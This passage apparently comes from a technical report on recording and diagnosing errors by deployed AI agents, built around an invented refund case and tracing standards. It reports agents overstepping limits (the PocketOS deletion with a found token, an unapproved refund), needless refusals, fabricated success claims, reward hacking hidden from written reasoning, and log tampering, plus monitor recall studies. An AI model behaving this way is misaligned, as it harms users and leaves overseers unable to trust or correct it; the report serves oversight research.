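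An outdated document may be mainly its owner's fault. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) codes responsibility separately from the type of failure, as "agentic", "non-agentic" or "mixed". In one example, an agent keeps retrying a failed tool call. The failure is agentic if the agent ignores the error message, and non-agentic if its request is valid but the outside service has changed. By the same logic, the shop is responsible if version 3 carried no date and was the only version the agent could find. If the agent had both versions and chose the older one, it bears much of the responsibility. If version 3 was the only one available but was marked "valid until 31 May", "mixed" seems right.

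Without a separate field for responsibility, researchers can classify the same error in very different ways. Ezell and colleagues would list the old document under context. Wang, Bai and colleagues classified an agent's reliance on an outdated database structure under "environment", and Galeone and colleagues counted an outdated company report as a fault in the agent's instructions. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the resulting counts can't be combined.

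The last hard case is an agent that misjudges what it is allowed to do. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses the example of a software travel agent that proposes a purchase above its budget. If the system recorded the budget correctly and blocked the purchase, the failure belongs mainly to the agent and its authority. If the information the agent worked from lacked a valid rule, the fault may lie in that information. The paper lets a reviewer name primary and contributing causes, and leave a case as "contested" when, for example, two systems give conflicting information about whether a shipment took place.

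Permission is also different from ability. The PocketOS agent had a token that could delete volumes, but the token did not mean anyone had authorised it to delete one. A coder should record what the agent was able to do, what it was allowed to do and, where there is evidence, what it believed it was allowed to do.

Agents can also underestimate their authority. Xie and colleagues describe a run in which a customer wanted a new address and a different laptop on the same order. The agent refused to make both changes because it decided that the policy allowed only one, although it had made both in another run under the same policy. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with shell commands. Needless refusals rarely look like incidents, but a deployer that records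 only overreach will keep tightening its rules and may never notice the customers it turns away.

### How well do coders agree?

In a pilot by Li and colleagues, coders agreed poorly at first, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. After the team calibrated its method, two people independently coded 150 failures from the software site GitHub and 80 from research papers. Kappa was then 0.71 and 0.79 for responsibility, and between 0.61 and 0.72 for the type of failure, the stage of work and the capability involved. These values suggest that different people can apply such categories fairly consistently, but many disagreements remain.

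Wang and colleagues also had to revise their protocol after a pilot. Their annotators, instances of a language model, reported 14 places across 20 runs where the vocabulary did not fit. The annotators also disagreed about the kind of error until the protocol included a short decision tree that separates defective task descriptions, fabrications, misread observations and wrong decisions.

For a rare class such as missed escalation, the raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading. Kappa corrects for this:

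kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find five missed escalations in 100 runs, and three of them are the same. The coders agree on 96 runs overall, but on only three of the seven that either one flagged. Coders who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree on about 90.5% of runs, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58.

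The same caution applies to the human check by Xie and colleagues. Two annotators agreed on 145 of 150 judgements about whether the simulated user had kept the task valid. But 148 of the cases were valid, and two people who always answered "valid" would have agreed every time.

A language model's labels can agree closely with a human annotator's and still be wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 between two experts on 40 runs, and 0.84 between a language model and one human annotator. The model may have learned to apply the categories much as that annotator did, including any mistakes.

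Some fields are easier to label consistently than others. Three experts labelled 50 runs for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, and they agreed more on failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the agent's report, than on those where they had to judge the agent's awareness of its own thinking. People labelling an upstream error will probably agree more on which version of a document the agent opened than on whether it was guessing. A deployer can have two people label a sample of incidents and report how well they agreed on each field, so that readers know which counts to trust.

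In their analysis of failure types, Xie and colleagues dropped cases on which their two judges disagreed, and they acknowledge that this may favour failures that are easy to classify. Doing the same in an incident record would remove many of the cases that most need a second look, so it would be better to keep both labels, with the reasons for each.

No published list is likely to fit every deployer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an early taxonomy that missed the most common failures in the project's own runs, although public taxonomies covered related ones. The third version came from labelling those runs, but the paper acknowledges that there is little evidence that this procedure improves an agent. A compromise is to keep the five fields fixed, so that records stay comparable, and let the list of classes grow with experience.

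### Do belief categories humanise software?

Classifying errors by an agent's beliefs can be criticized for treating software as a person, and some labels do encourage that mistake. Pysklo and colleagues use "confirmation bias", a term from human psychology, to describe an agent ignoring contradictory error messages. A manager who reads that label might try to fix the problem with a reminder to keep an open mind, when a harness that stops after a repeated error would work better. Blaming the agent's "belief" can also draw attention away from the people who left an old policy in the document store.

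The fields reduce this risk because a coder can fill in most of them without describing the agent's mental state. For example, the coder can write "The agent read version 3, and version 4 was in force" or "the agent did not query the volume before deleting it". Because responsibility has a separate code, the coder still considers the document's owner.

However, removing belief from the record altogether would discard useful information. Recording that the agent believed the refund window was 30 days, and not just that it refunded a 20-day-old order, lets the shop predict other errors. The agent will wrongly accept other requests made between day 15 and day 30, and will probably refuse one on day 31. The shop can test this by giving the agent more requests. If the agent refuses a request from day 25, the coder was probably wrong about the belief and should change the entry.

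Ezell and colleagues warn that scientific understanding of how agents process information is still at an early stage, and that their own cognitive categories may have to change. This is another reason to store the evidence for a belief alongside its label, so that somebody can reclassify old cases.

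## What would a deployer have to log?

A reviewer can classify an error only if the deployer's software saved the evidence while the agent was working. Ordinary tracing tools already record an agent's model calls and tool calls, which can supply much of that evidence. But a standard that several major coding agents use omits the contents of those calls by default. It also has no field for a document's version, an assumption, or a decision not to ask a person, so a deployer has to add those fields.

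### How tracing works

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with its start time, end time and the identifier of the larger operation it belongs to, so the spans form a tree. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes naming rules called semantic conventions so that different tools describe the same operation the same way.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the tree for a coding agent. At the top is one "invoke_agent" span for the whole run. Below it are a "chat" span for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each use of a tool. The refund run of 21 June might look like this:

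- invoke_agent: the refund agent handles the request
  - chat: the model asks for the returns policy
  - execute_tool: the harness fetches the policy
  - chat: the model asks for the order
  - execute_tool: the harness fetches the order
  - chat: the model asks for a payment
  - execute_tool: the harness sends the payment

The harness writes these spans, so the order of events doesn't depend on the model's own account of them.

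The conventions provide a separate "retrieval" span for when the agent searches a collection of documents instead of opening a known file. This span was added only in version 1.40, according to a version history by Greptime (2026). Tools written for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep their old format unless the user opts in to the new one, so a deployer may have to change a setting to get the span.

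### What the standard records

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises tools not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. The table applies this default to the refund.

| Status | Information | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Usually recorded | Operation, provider, model, token counts, tool name, type of any error, timing | The agent used three tools and nothing failed |
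| Optional | Instructions, messages, tool arguments and results, search queries, retrieved documents | The policy's text, the two $240 items, the $480 payment |
| No standard field | Document version, whether a newer version exists, assumptions, escalation checks | Version 3, the guess about the limit, the decision not to ask |

With the default settings, the trace wouldn't even include the amount of the refund.

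Turning on the optional fields helps, but not enough to identify the old policy. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. The score measures how well a document matches the search, and an old policy may match as well as a new one. A deployer can also record each document's version.

OpenTelemetry may add the missing fields later. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these definitions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The new definitions include operations for planning and memory. Until these definitions are stable, a deployer should record which version of the conventions its tools follow and use its own names for any extra fields.

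### Tools with different defaults

OpenAI's software kit for building agents records more. According to Panaversity, a training site, the kit's traces include the model's inputs and outputs and the tool data unless the deployer turns this off. OpenAI's *Tracing module* also lets a developer add a "processor", code that runs whenever a span starts or ends. The shop could write one that copies the policy's version into its own log after each lookup.

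Claude Code exports its data through OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic, it can log each prompt, model request, error and tool result as an event, and it offers traces in beta. The monitoring company Fiddler AI says those traces omit the model's responses and the tools' inputs and outputs. An investigator with only the traces could see that the agent had run a command, but not which one. The log events may fill some of these gaps, so a deployer should run a test task and check what data arrives before relying on the logs or the traces.

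Some deployers record traffic at a gateway, a server that all their calls to AI models pass through. Wang, whose employer sells gateways, cautions that a gateway misses tools and document lookups that run inside the application. If the refund agent opens the policy from the shop's own disk, the gateway records only what the harness later sends to the model.

### What each record reveals about a belief

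Ezell and colleagues group the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They mark which kinds of cause each item can reveal. They count only three items as evidence of cognitive errors, leaving aside those that mainly help to reconstruct an incident. These three are the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and log metadata such as timestamps. They treat retrieved documents as evidence about the context.

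An investigator of a false belief needs the agent's text and actions, which indicate what it was treating as true, and the document, which indicates where the agent got the idea. To show that the belief was false, the shop also needs a record of which policy was in force on 21 June.

#### Activity logs

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, including the parts of the harness. With these records, an investigator in the Gemini CLI case could have compared what the computer returned with what the harness passed to the model, and seen whether the agent overlooked an error message or never received one.

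#### System documentation

System documentation includes the exact versions of the model and harness, and a log of changes to them. A deployer would also have to log the standing instructions, because a belief that looks like a guess may have come from them. For example, if the shop's instructions to the refund agent contained the phrase "items above $250", the agent would have had a reason to apply the limit to each item, and the shop would need to correct its wording.

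#### Tool information

An error counts as a wrong assumption only if the agent could have checked, so the reviewer needs to know which tools the agent had at the time. OpenTelemetry makes logging the list of tools optional because the list can be long. A deployer can save each version of the list once and log only the version number for each run.

Ezell and colleagues also want deployers to record how the agent gained access to a tool, and the tool's state before, during and after use. At PocketOS, a record of access would have shown that the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. They also suggest that reports link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation, since the page may change before anyone investigates.

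For agents that work by clicking on a screen, the log should also identify what the agent clicked, such as an "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a log entry for a click on some region of a page is hard to interpret.

### Memory as a source of old information

To detect tampering, Pustozerova and colleagues would also log memory reads and writes, which Ezell and colleagues don't list separately. The same records would help with honest mistakes.

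Suppose the refund agent had saved the note "Returns window is 30 days" on 20 May, and on 21 June it read the note without opening the policy. It would still follow version 3 even if the shop had deleted every copy of that version. The trace would contain no policy lookup, so a check of document versions would find nothing wrong.

When the agent writes a note, the harness should record the note's source and which version of that source the agent used. It should also record the note's identifier each time the agent reads it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording a version number for outside data, or a full copy if the data has no versions or the agent can change it. An agent can usually change its own notes, so without a copy, the note that an investigator finds in July may differ from the one the agent read in June.

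He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose storing beliefs as separate objects. They write a belief as

b = (φ, J, τ)

where φ is its content, J is the set of evidence and earlier beliefs that led to it, and τ is when the agent formed it. A separate log, which nobody can edit, holds the evidence. In the refund case, the belief "the window is 30 days" would have version 3 in its J. The belief "this order qualifies" would have the 30-day belief and the delivery date in its J. When the shop withdraws version 3, it can follow these links to find every conclusion that depended on it.

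He and Yu call a belief a "hallucinated premise" if the log contains no evidence to support it. The agent's belief about the approval limit might well qualify. Their design is still far from everyday use, because they have tested it only in simulation and they assume that the links between beliefs and evidence are recorded reliably, which is hard to guarantee when a model supplies them.

### Stale guidance: record the version

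To detect stale guidance, a deployer needs four fields for every document an agent reads:

- the document's identifier;
- its version;
- the time the agent retrieved it;
- whether a newer version had replaced it by then.

The harness can fill in the first three as it fetches the document. For the fourth, the shop needs a register of which version is in force and from what date.

The next table shows four invented requests, including the two refunds from June.

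| Date of request | Days since delivery | Decision | Version read | Version in force | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 18 | Refund | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 10 June | 9 | Refund | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 21 June | 20 | Refund | 3 | 4 | No |
| 24 June | 35 | Refuse | 3 | 4 | Yes |

An ordinary action log would contain the first three columns, and nothing in them looks odd. The shop only has to add the version field. Comparing that field with the register picks out the last three requests, only one of which ended badly. The comparison doesn't require the agent's reasoning, the customer's message or anyone's judgement. It would have flagged the problem on 10 June, 11 days before the harmful refund.

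If the harness can look up the version in force, it could block old ones from reaching the agent, which would be better than logging the mistake. The log is still useful because people forget to update registers. If the shop enters version 4 three weeks late, it can search the log for every earlier decision that relied on version 3.

This method fails when a document is out of date but nobody has written a new version. That may have been the case at Amazon, which didn't say whether a current page existed alongside its outdated wiki. For such pages, the best substitute is to log the date when somebody last confirmed the contents and give a warning once that date is too old. Somebody may also edit a file without changing its version number. The harness can detect this by storing a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes when the text does.

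### Wrong assumptions: list them before acting

An agent doesn't make a tool call when it guesses, so the action log doesn't show the guess. The most direct remedy is to have the agent state its assumptions.

Before any consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, the harness could prompt the agent for a short list of assumptions that would change the action if they were false. The agent would mark each assumption "checked" or "unchecked" and, for those it checked, cite the step where it did so. The harness can confirm that the cited step exists and came earlier, but not that it supports the assumption.

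The refund agent's list might read:

- The customer has 30 days to return the order. Checked: policy lookup.
- The $250 limit applies to each item. Unchecked.

The first assumption is false even though the agent checked it, because the agent checked it against the old policy. The shop needs both the list and the version field, since the list would miss the stale guidance and the version field would miss the guess about the limit.

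The agent has to write its list of assumptions before it acts. At PocketOS, the agent disclosed its guess that the deletion would affect only the test environment afterwards, when the company's founder asked for an explanation. If it had written down that guess beforehand and marked it "unchecked", the record would have been better evidence, and the harness could have stopped the deletion until someone looked up the volume. Agents may still report their assumptions inaccurately, or fail to list something they take for granted, as Gemini CLI's agent apparently did with its missing folder.

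*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly recommends recording, for every executed action, the evidence the system used, the signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. The paper is a perspective article and doesn't test the proposal. It also describes "uncertainty laundering", in which a weakly supported output becomes a polished document with no sign of the original doubt. To prevent this, the harness could keep the "unchecked" mark attached when the agent copies an assumption into its notes.

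### Missed escalations: record the decision not to ask

A missed escalation is an omission, so by default it produces no log entry. On 21 June nobody at the shop received a request for approval, but small refunds that didn't need approval produced no request either. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to log every time the agent or the harness evaluated an escalation rule, including when the result was "no approval needed". Each entry should contain the rule, the inputs and the result.

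Claude Code can already log something similar for permission decisions about tools. According to Anthropic, each logged event contains the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and its source, which might be a user, a configuration setting or a hook (a script the deployer has installed). Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, likewise logs whether a user approved or rejected an action or existing permissions allowed it automatically. These records can show that an agent didn't ask for approval because its deployer had told it not to.

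But permission to use a payment tool is different from permission to pay $480. The shop would need its own entry for the approval rule:

- Rule: a person must approve refunds above $250.
- Input: $240.
- Result: no approval needed.

The next entry in the log is a payment of $480. A simple script could compare the two amounts and flag the run.

The input in this example is $240 because the agent evaluated the rule itself, so the entry is good evidence of what the agent believed. If the harness had evaluated the rule using the payment request, the input would have been $480 and the harness would have stopped the payment. Kasneci and Kasneci argue for this second arrangement, in which the model proposes actions and something outside it authorises them. It is the better choice for any rule that depends only on a number.

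A rule for logging evident uncertainty is harder to write. A deployer can choose triggers, such as two sources disagreeing, a lookup returning nothing, or an important assumption remaining unchecked. The harness would then log each trigger and whether the agent asked anyone. These triggers will miss some cases in which a sensible employee would have asked.

The agent may also never evaluate the rule. Since every payment should have an evaluation before it, the shop can search for payments without one. This works only if the log is complete. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of runs to save space, so a missing evaluation could be one that the system didn't save. The shop should therefore keep a record of every payment and escalation check.

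### The complete record for the refund

The table below lists these additions for the refund of 21 June. "Software" marks entries that come from the harness or another of the shop's systems, and "model" marks entries that the agent stated.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Identifier; versions of the model, harness and instructions | Software |
| Request | Return of two $240 items delivered on 1 June | Software |
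| Documents received | Returns policy, version 3 only | Software |
| Retrieval time | 21 June, 10:02 | Software |
| Document status | Replaced by version 4 on 1 June | Software, using the register |
| Memory | No notes read or written | Software |
| Tools available | Policy lookup, order lookup, payment, message to staff | Software |
| First assumption | The window is 30 days (checked: policy lookup) | Model |
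| Second assumption | The $250 limit applies to each item (unchecked) | Model |
| Escalation check | Limit $250, input $240, no approval needed | Model |
| Human decision | None requested | Software |
| Action | Payment of $480, successful | Software |
| Onset | Policy lookup for the window; comparison with $250 for the limit | Reviewer |
| Basis | An old policy for the window; a guess for the limit | Reviewer |
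| Contrary evidence | None known; version 4 did not reach the agent | Reviewer |
| Missed check | Comparing versions; asking a member of staff | Reviewer |
| Outcome | A refund six days too late and without approval | Reviewer |
| Class | Stale guidance; wrong assumption leading to missed escalation | Reviewer |
| Responsibility | The shop for the old policy; undecided for the limit | Reviewer |

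Software fills in nine of the 19 fields and the model fills in three, all without human input. A reviewer needs to complete the other seven only when a person or an automatic check has flagged the run.

Without two of the software's entries, a reviewer would have to guess which documents the agent received and which tools it had. The list of documents shows that only version 3 reached the agent, so the shop should fix its document store. The list of tools includes a way to message staff, so the agent could have asked about the limit.

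OpenTelemetry has a standard event for evaluation results, with a name, a score, a label and an explanation. A reviewer could use it to attach the label "stale guidance" and the reasons for it to the original trace. The reviewer's entries should stay separate from the evidence so that someone who disagrees can add a second opinion without changing what the first reviewer saw.

The agent shouldn't be able to change its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide its actions, and recommend tamper-resistant storage. An honest mistake can also destroy a log. At PocketOS, a log stored in the deleted volume would have been lost along with the backups.

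### How long to keep the logs

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. They suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as making purchases. In 2025, when they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If the shop relied on a developer's 30-day copy and discovered the old policy on 1 August, the record of 21 June would already be gone.

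The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logs that are kept for at least six months. As Pustozerova and colleagues note, it doesn't specify fields for tool calls or memory writes. They add that six months may be too short to recognise an attack that builds up gradually. An old note in an agent's memory could go unnoticed for just as long. The July 2026 amendments postponed these and other high-risk requirements, which wouldn't cover the refund agent even once in force.

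The shop could keep different parts of the log for different periods. Document version numbers and the results of escalation checks take up little space and needn't contain any customer data, so the shop could keep them for years. It could delete the full messages after, say, 90 days unless somebody has opened an investigation. It should also keep old policies for as long as any log entry refers to them, because a version number is of little use without the text.

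### Redaction and zero retention

An incident report need not include everything in the logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs and giving investigators fuller ones on request. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of messages separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer can then see the order of events without reading customers' messages.

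Redaction can also remove the evidence. Software that blacks out every date and amount would delete the delivery date, the date of the request and both $240 prices, so nobody could tell that the refund was late or over the limit. The shop should remove names and addresses and replace each customer's identity with a consistent code. Cutting long messages short, which OpenTelemetry allows, can also remove evidence, such as the approval rule.

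Some developers offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagules accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. But the contract limits only what the developer stores, and the deployer can still save the same text because it passes through the deployer's harness. The deployer may need different logging software, since Panaversity notes that organisations with zero-retention policies can't use OpenAI's tracing.

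A deployer may have chosen zero retention because it doesn't want the text stored anywhere, even on its own servers. It could still keep the document versions, retrieval times and escalation results. The shop could establish from these records that its agent had read version 3 on 21 June and compared $240 with the limit, but it would not have the agent's explanation for either.

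## Can the original error be found in a log?

The original error can sometimes be found in a log. An investigator who already suspects a document can confirm or rule it out in minutes by comparing version numbers. Without such a lead, the best published search tools find the exact step where a run went wrong in roughly a quarter to a half of failed runs. They do worst on errors near the start of a run, where false beliefs often form.

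### Three kinds of evidence

An investigator can use what the agent read, what it wrote while working, and what it writes afterwards when asked for an explanation. These sources differ a lot in reliability.

| Evidence | In the refund run | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent read | Version 3 of the returns policy | Which information reached the agent | The agent may have ignored it |
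| What it wrote while working | "Delivered 20 days ago, so within the 30-day window" | Which belief the agent stated before it acted | It may leave out what drove the action |
| What it writes afterwards | "I assumed the limit applied to each item" | A possible explanation to test | The agent now knows that something went wrong |

The record of what the agent read is the strongest evidence because the harness creates it. It is enough on its own if the agent read only version 3 and then applied a 30-day window. If the agent had read both versions, the investigator would also need the agent's written reasoning to see which one it relied on.

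### Why written reasoning can leave out the cause

Most current models write out some reasoning before they act. This reasoning is often informative because it influences what comes next, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not be a complete record of how the model reached its decision. The rest of the input and the model's training also influence the action, and the written reasoning may omit some of these influences. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led to the result.

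An agent can leave an honest mistake unmentioned because it takes something for granted. The refund agent might write "both items are under $250, so no approval is needed" without stating its assumption that the limit applies to each item. An investigator could infer the assumption from that sentence, but not if the agent wrote only "no approval needed".

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacking", or earning a good score without doing the task as intended, reached the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, but it also created an incentive to leave it out of the reasoning.

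Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving.

The 61% figure is easy to misread because it measures words, not shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell much less, from 88.8% to 63.6%. The model may have kept mentioning many shortcuts but in fewer words.

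In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. But the experiment was small and used a model that Google did not release, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

The result also concerns shortcuts that the model had a reason to hide, and an agent with a false belief about a returns window has no such reason. So the reasoning is probably better evidence of honest mistakes than of cheating. But a trace doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so a deployer who relies on written reasoning in incident reports should ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalized that reasoning during training.

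Models may also differ in how much they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, as measured by a benchmark created after the model's release. A deployer who changes models should therefore not assume that the new model's reasoning is as informative as the old one's.

An investigator can give some weight to a belief that the agent stated before it acted, especially if the action is consistent with it. The absence of a statement is much weaker evidence. If the refund agent never expressed doubt about the limit, it may have been confident, or it may have been uncertain without recording it.

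### Checking an agent's confession

When people ask an agent after an accident why it did what it did, it produces an answer from the question and whatever part of the run is still in its input, and it may fill gaps with a plausible story. The answer can still sound like testimony, particularly if it includes an apology. A question such as "Why did you ignore the approval rule?" also suggests an answer, because it presupposes that the agent knew the rule.

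Agents' statements about their own work can be unreliable just when a run has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed coding runs, for instance by claiming results with fake evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. These figures cover only false claims of success, so they don't measure how often agents falsely admit fault. But they are a good reason to check an agent's account before accepting it.

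The investigator can split a confession into separate statements and compare each with the trace. Suppose that on 5 July a manager asks the refund agent about the $480 payment.

| What the agent writes on 5 July | What the trace from 21 June contains | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the returns policy." | A policy lookup that returned version 3 | Confirmed, with the version added |
| "I assumed the limit applied to each item." | An escalation check that compared $240 with $250 | Supported |
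| "I wanted to spare the customer a delay." | Nothing about a delay | Unsupported |
| "I should have asked a member of staff." | No request for approval | The omission is confirmed; "should" is a judgement |

The third statement may be true, but the shop shouldn't change anything because of it. If a manager accepted it without checking, the shop might add an instruction not to hurry, which wouldn't address the approval limit.

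The investigator should ask a question such as "What did you believe the approval limit applied to?" rather than accuse the agent, and should ask it before telling the agent about the loss. Putting the same question to several copies of the agent, each with the same trace, also helps. If their explanations differ, at least some of them are made up. Agreement is less informative, because copies of one model may all give the same plausible but wrong explanation.

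Outsiders can't check the PocketOS agent's confession in this way because its earlier trace is unpublished, so the confession remains a hypothesis.

### Searching failed runs for the first error

Reading a long trace takes time, so researchers have built tools that search for the error automatically. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) tested one on 102 failed runs by coding agents, which averaged 52 steps. Two people had marked the "decisive" error in each run, meaning the first step whose correction would have turned failure into success. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78.

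TrajAudit first has a language model look at the failed test and guess which phase of the work caused the failure. The software then hides most of the tool outputs, keeping those that contain a code change or a word such as "error" or "exception". Finally, the model looks for the decisive step and can reopen any hidden output.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, TrajAudit identified the exact step of the original error in 52% of runs, compared with 30% for the best earlier methods. It came within three steps in 66% of runs, and its explanation of the error matched the human explanation in 53%.

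Accuracy depended heavily on where in the run the error occurred. It was only 19% to 26%, depending on the model, for errors in the first fifth of a run, and 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. When TrajAudit was wrong, it named a later step in 81% of cases, and the average delay was 14.5 steps.

Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an early error leaves no visible change from correct to incorrect work. If an agent misunderstands the task at step 2, every later step is consistent with that misunderstanding. The tool tends to choose the step where the flawed plan first appears in code, or where its effects become obvious. In the refund case, that would mean choosing the payment rather than the policy lookup.

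Results would probably be worse on the refund run for other reasons too. The run has no failed test to start from. Its policy lookup contains neither a code change nor an error message, so TrajAudit would hide the most important output in the trace unless the model reopened it. The 102 test cases were also cleaner than most real incidents, because the researchers started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks, unfair tests or more than one failed test.

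Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, tested a different tool on several collections of failed runs. It found the exact step of the error in 34% of cases on average. It did so in 24% of coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, and in 53% of shorter runs from a benchmark of customer-service and similar tasks, which are closest to the refund agent's work. Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro directly to find the error worked just as well on those shorter runs, so the tool helped mainly on the other collections.

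The original error can be hard to find partly because a failed run usually contains many errors. In a sample of 50 runs, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was critical. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. Another 7% were never corrected but did no damage, as when an agent miscounted its search results and never used the count.

To limit false positives, TrajDebug must support every suspected error with two quotes, one showing the agent's mistaken statement or action and the other showing the instruction, observation or earlier statement it contradicts. Incident reports could usefully adopt the same rule, but it can miss errors caused by outdated guidance. If version 4 never reached the refund agent, nothing in the trace contradicts the 30-day window, so the tool would have to discard a correctly flagged error unless someone added the current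 policy to the material it searches.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid asking a large model about every run. The method learns from 100 successful runs how a model's internal representations usually change from step to step, then flags steps in failed runs that depart from this pattern. It is 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt a model, and was more accurate in the paper's tests.

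This approach might still miss an outdated policy, because runs that read version 3 and refunded a 20-day-old order were successful until 31 May. The method also needs access to a model's internal representations, which a deployer usually doesn't have if it rents a closed model.

An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. When Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's findings into advice and had the agents retry the same tasks, success improved by 10.8% on average. In an incident report, though, a step identified as the original error should count only as a lead until someone has read the steps before it.

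### Monitoring a run in progress

A monitor that reads the trace while the agent is working could in principle stop an error before it causes harm. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monitor was given only the beginning of a coding run, not its outcome, and had to classify whether the run had already passed the point from which the agent never recovered. The test used 2,659 excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

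The monitor's precision was 82%, meaning that 82% of its flags were correct. But its recall, the share of actual problems that it flagged, was only 18.2% when it had just the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements.

The requirements helped much more with some causes than with others:

| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task name only | Recall with the requirements |
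|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |

A problem in the environment often produces a recognisable error message, but a false premise may look sensible unless the monitor has information about what the task required. Even with that information, the monitor missed about two-thirds of the failures that began with a false premise.

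The shop should give the monitor its own copy of the current rules. If the monitor receives version 3 from the same document store, it will approve the refund on day 20 because it shares the agent's false belief. If it receives version 4 and a clear statement that the $250 limit applies to the total, it has a fair chance of detecting both mistakes.

The monitor's median warning also came late, at the moment the run became unrecoverable, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point. A warning at that moment may be useless if the irreversible step is a payment or a deletion. On this evidence, such a monitor is better for choosing runs to review later than for preventing harm.

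### Errors hidden in successful runs

The studies of failed runs can't show how many errors a deployer would find in runs that ended well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at this in *OpenClawBench*, for which they collected 31,264 runs by OpenClaw agents built on six open-weight models. The tasks came from an existing tool-use benchmark, and an automatic check decided whether the agent had completed each one.

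The agents passed the automatic check in 31,135 runs and failed it in 129. A language model then examined how they had worked and labelled 2,904 of the successful runs, or 9.33%, as anomalous. Anyone who looked only at the failures would have missed these anomalous runs.

The labels cover five kinds of anomaly:

- The agent saw signs that it lacked a necessary capability but pressed on without justification.
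- It wrote or changed something before resolving an important ambiguity.
- It made a strong commitment on weak evidence.
- It wrote to an outside system before checking enough.
- It ignored errors and moved on to riskier actions.

Several of these overlap with wrong assumptions and missed escalations. None is specifically about outdated documents, so the 9.33% isn't an estimate of how often agents start from a false belief.

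The labelling model marked as anomalous 92.7% of the successful runs that showed high-risk signs, such as changes made despite unresolved uncertainty. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the model received the risk ratings as a guide, which may partly explain why it marked so many runs as anomalous.

To check the labels, two people judged 300 runs without seeing how they had been labelled. The labels matched the final human verdict in 93.3% of cases. But the people found only 25 anomalous runs, so labelling every run normal would have matched their verdict in 91.7% of cases. The two people agreed with each other in 92.7% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.62.

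Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested how well models could detect the anomalies. They trained a fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, on thousands of labelled runs and compared it with two untuned models on another 2,646 runs, of which 391 (14.8%) were labelled anomalous.

| Detector | Share of runs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 49.8% | 24.1% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4, untuned | 41.6% | 28.9% | 81.3% |
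| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 18.2% | 66.0% | 81.3% |

All three models found the same share of anomalies, but the untuned ones flagged nearly half of all runs, so tuning mostly reduced false alarms.

Some of this over-flagging came from vague instructions. Liu, Liu and colleagues gave several untuned models a full guide to the five anomalies and tested them on the 300 runs with human labels. GPT-5.4's precision rose from 17% to 41%. MiniMax-M3's rose from 19% to 54%, and it found all 25 anomalous runs. A deployer can write a guide like this in a few days without training a model, so it makes sense to try it first.

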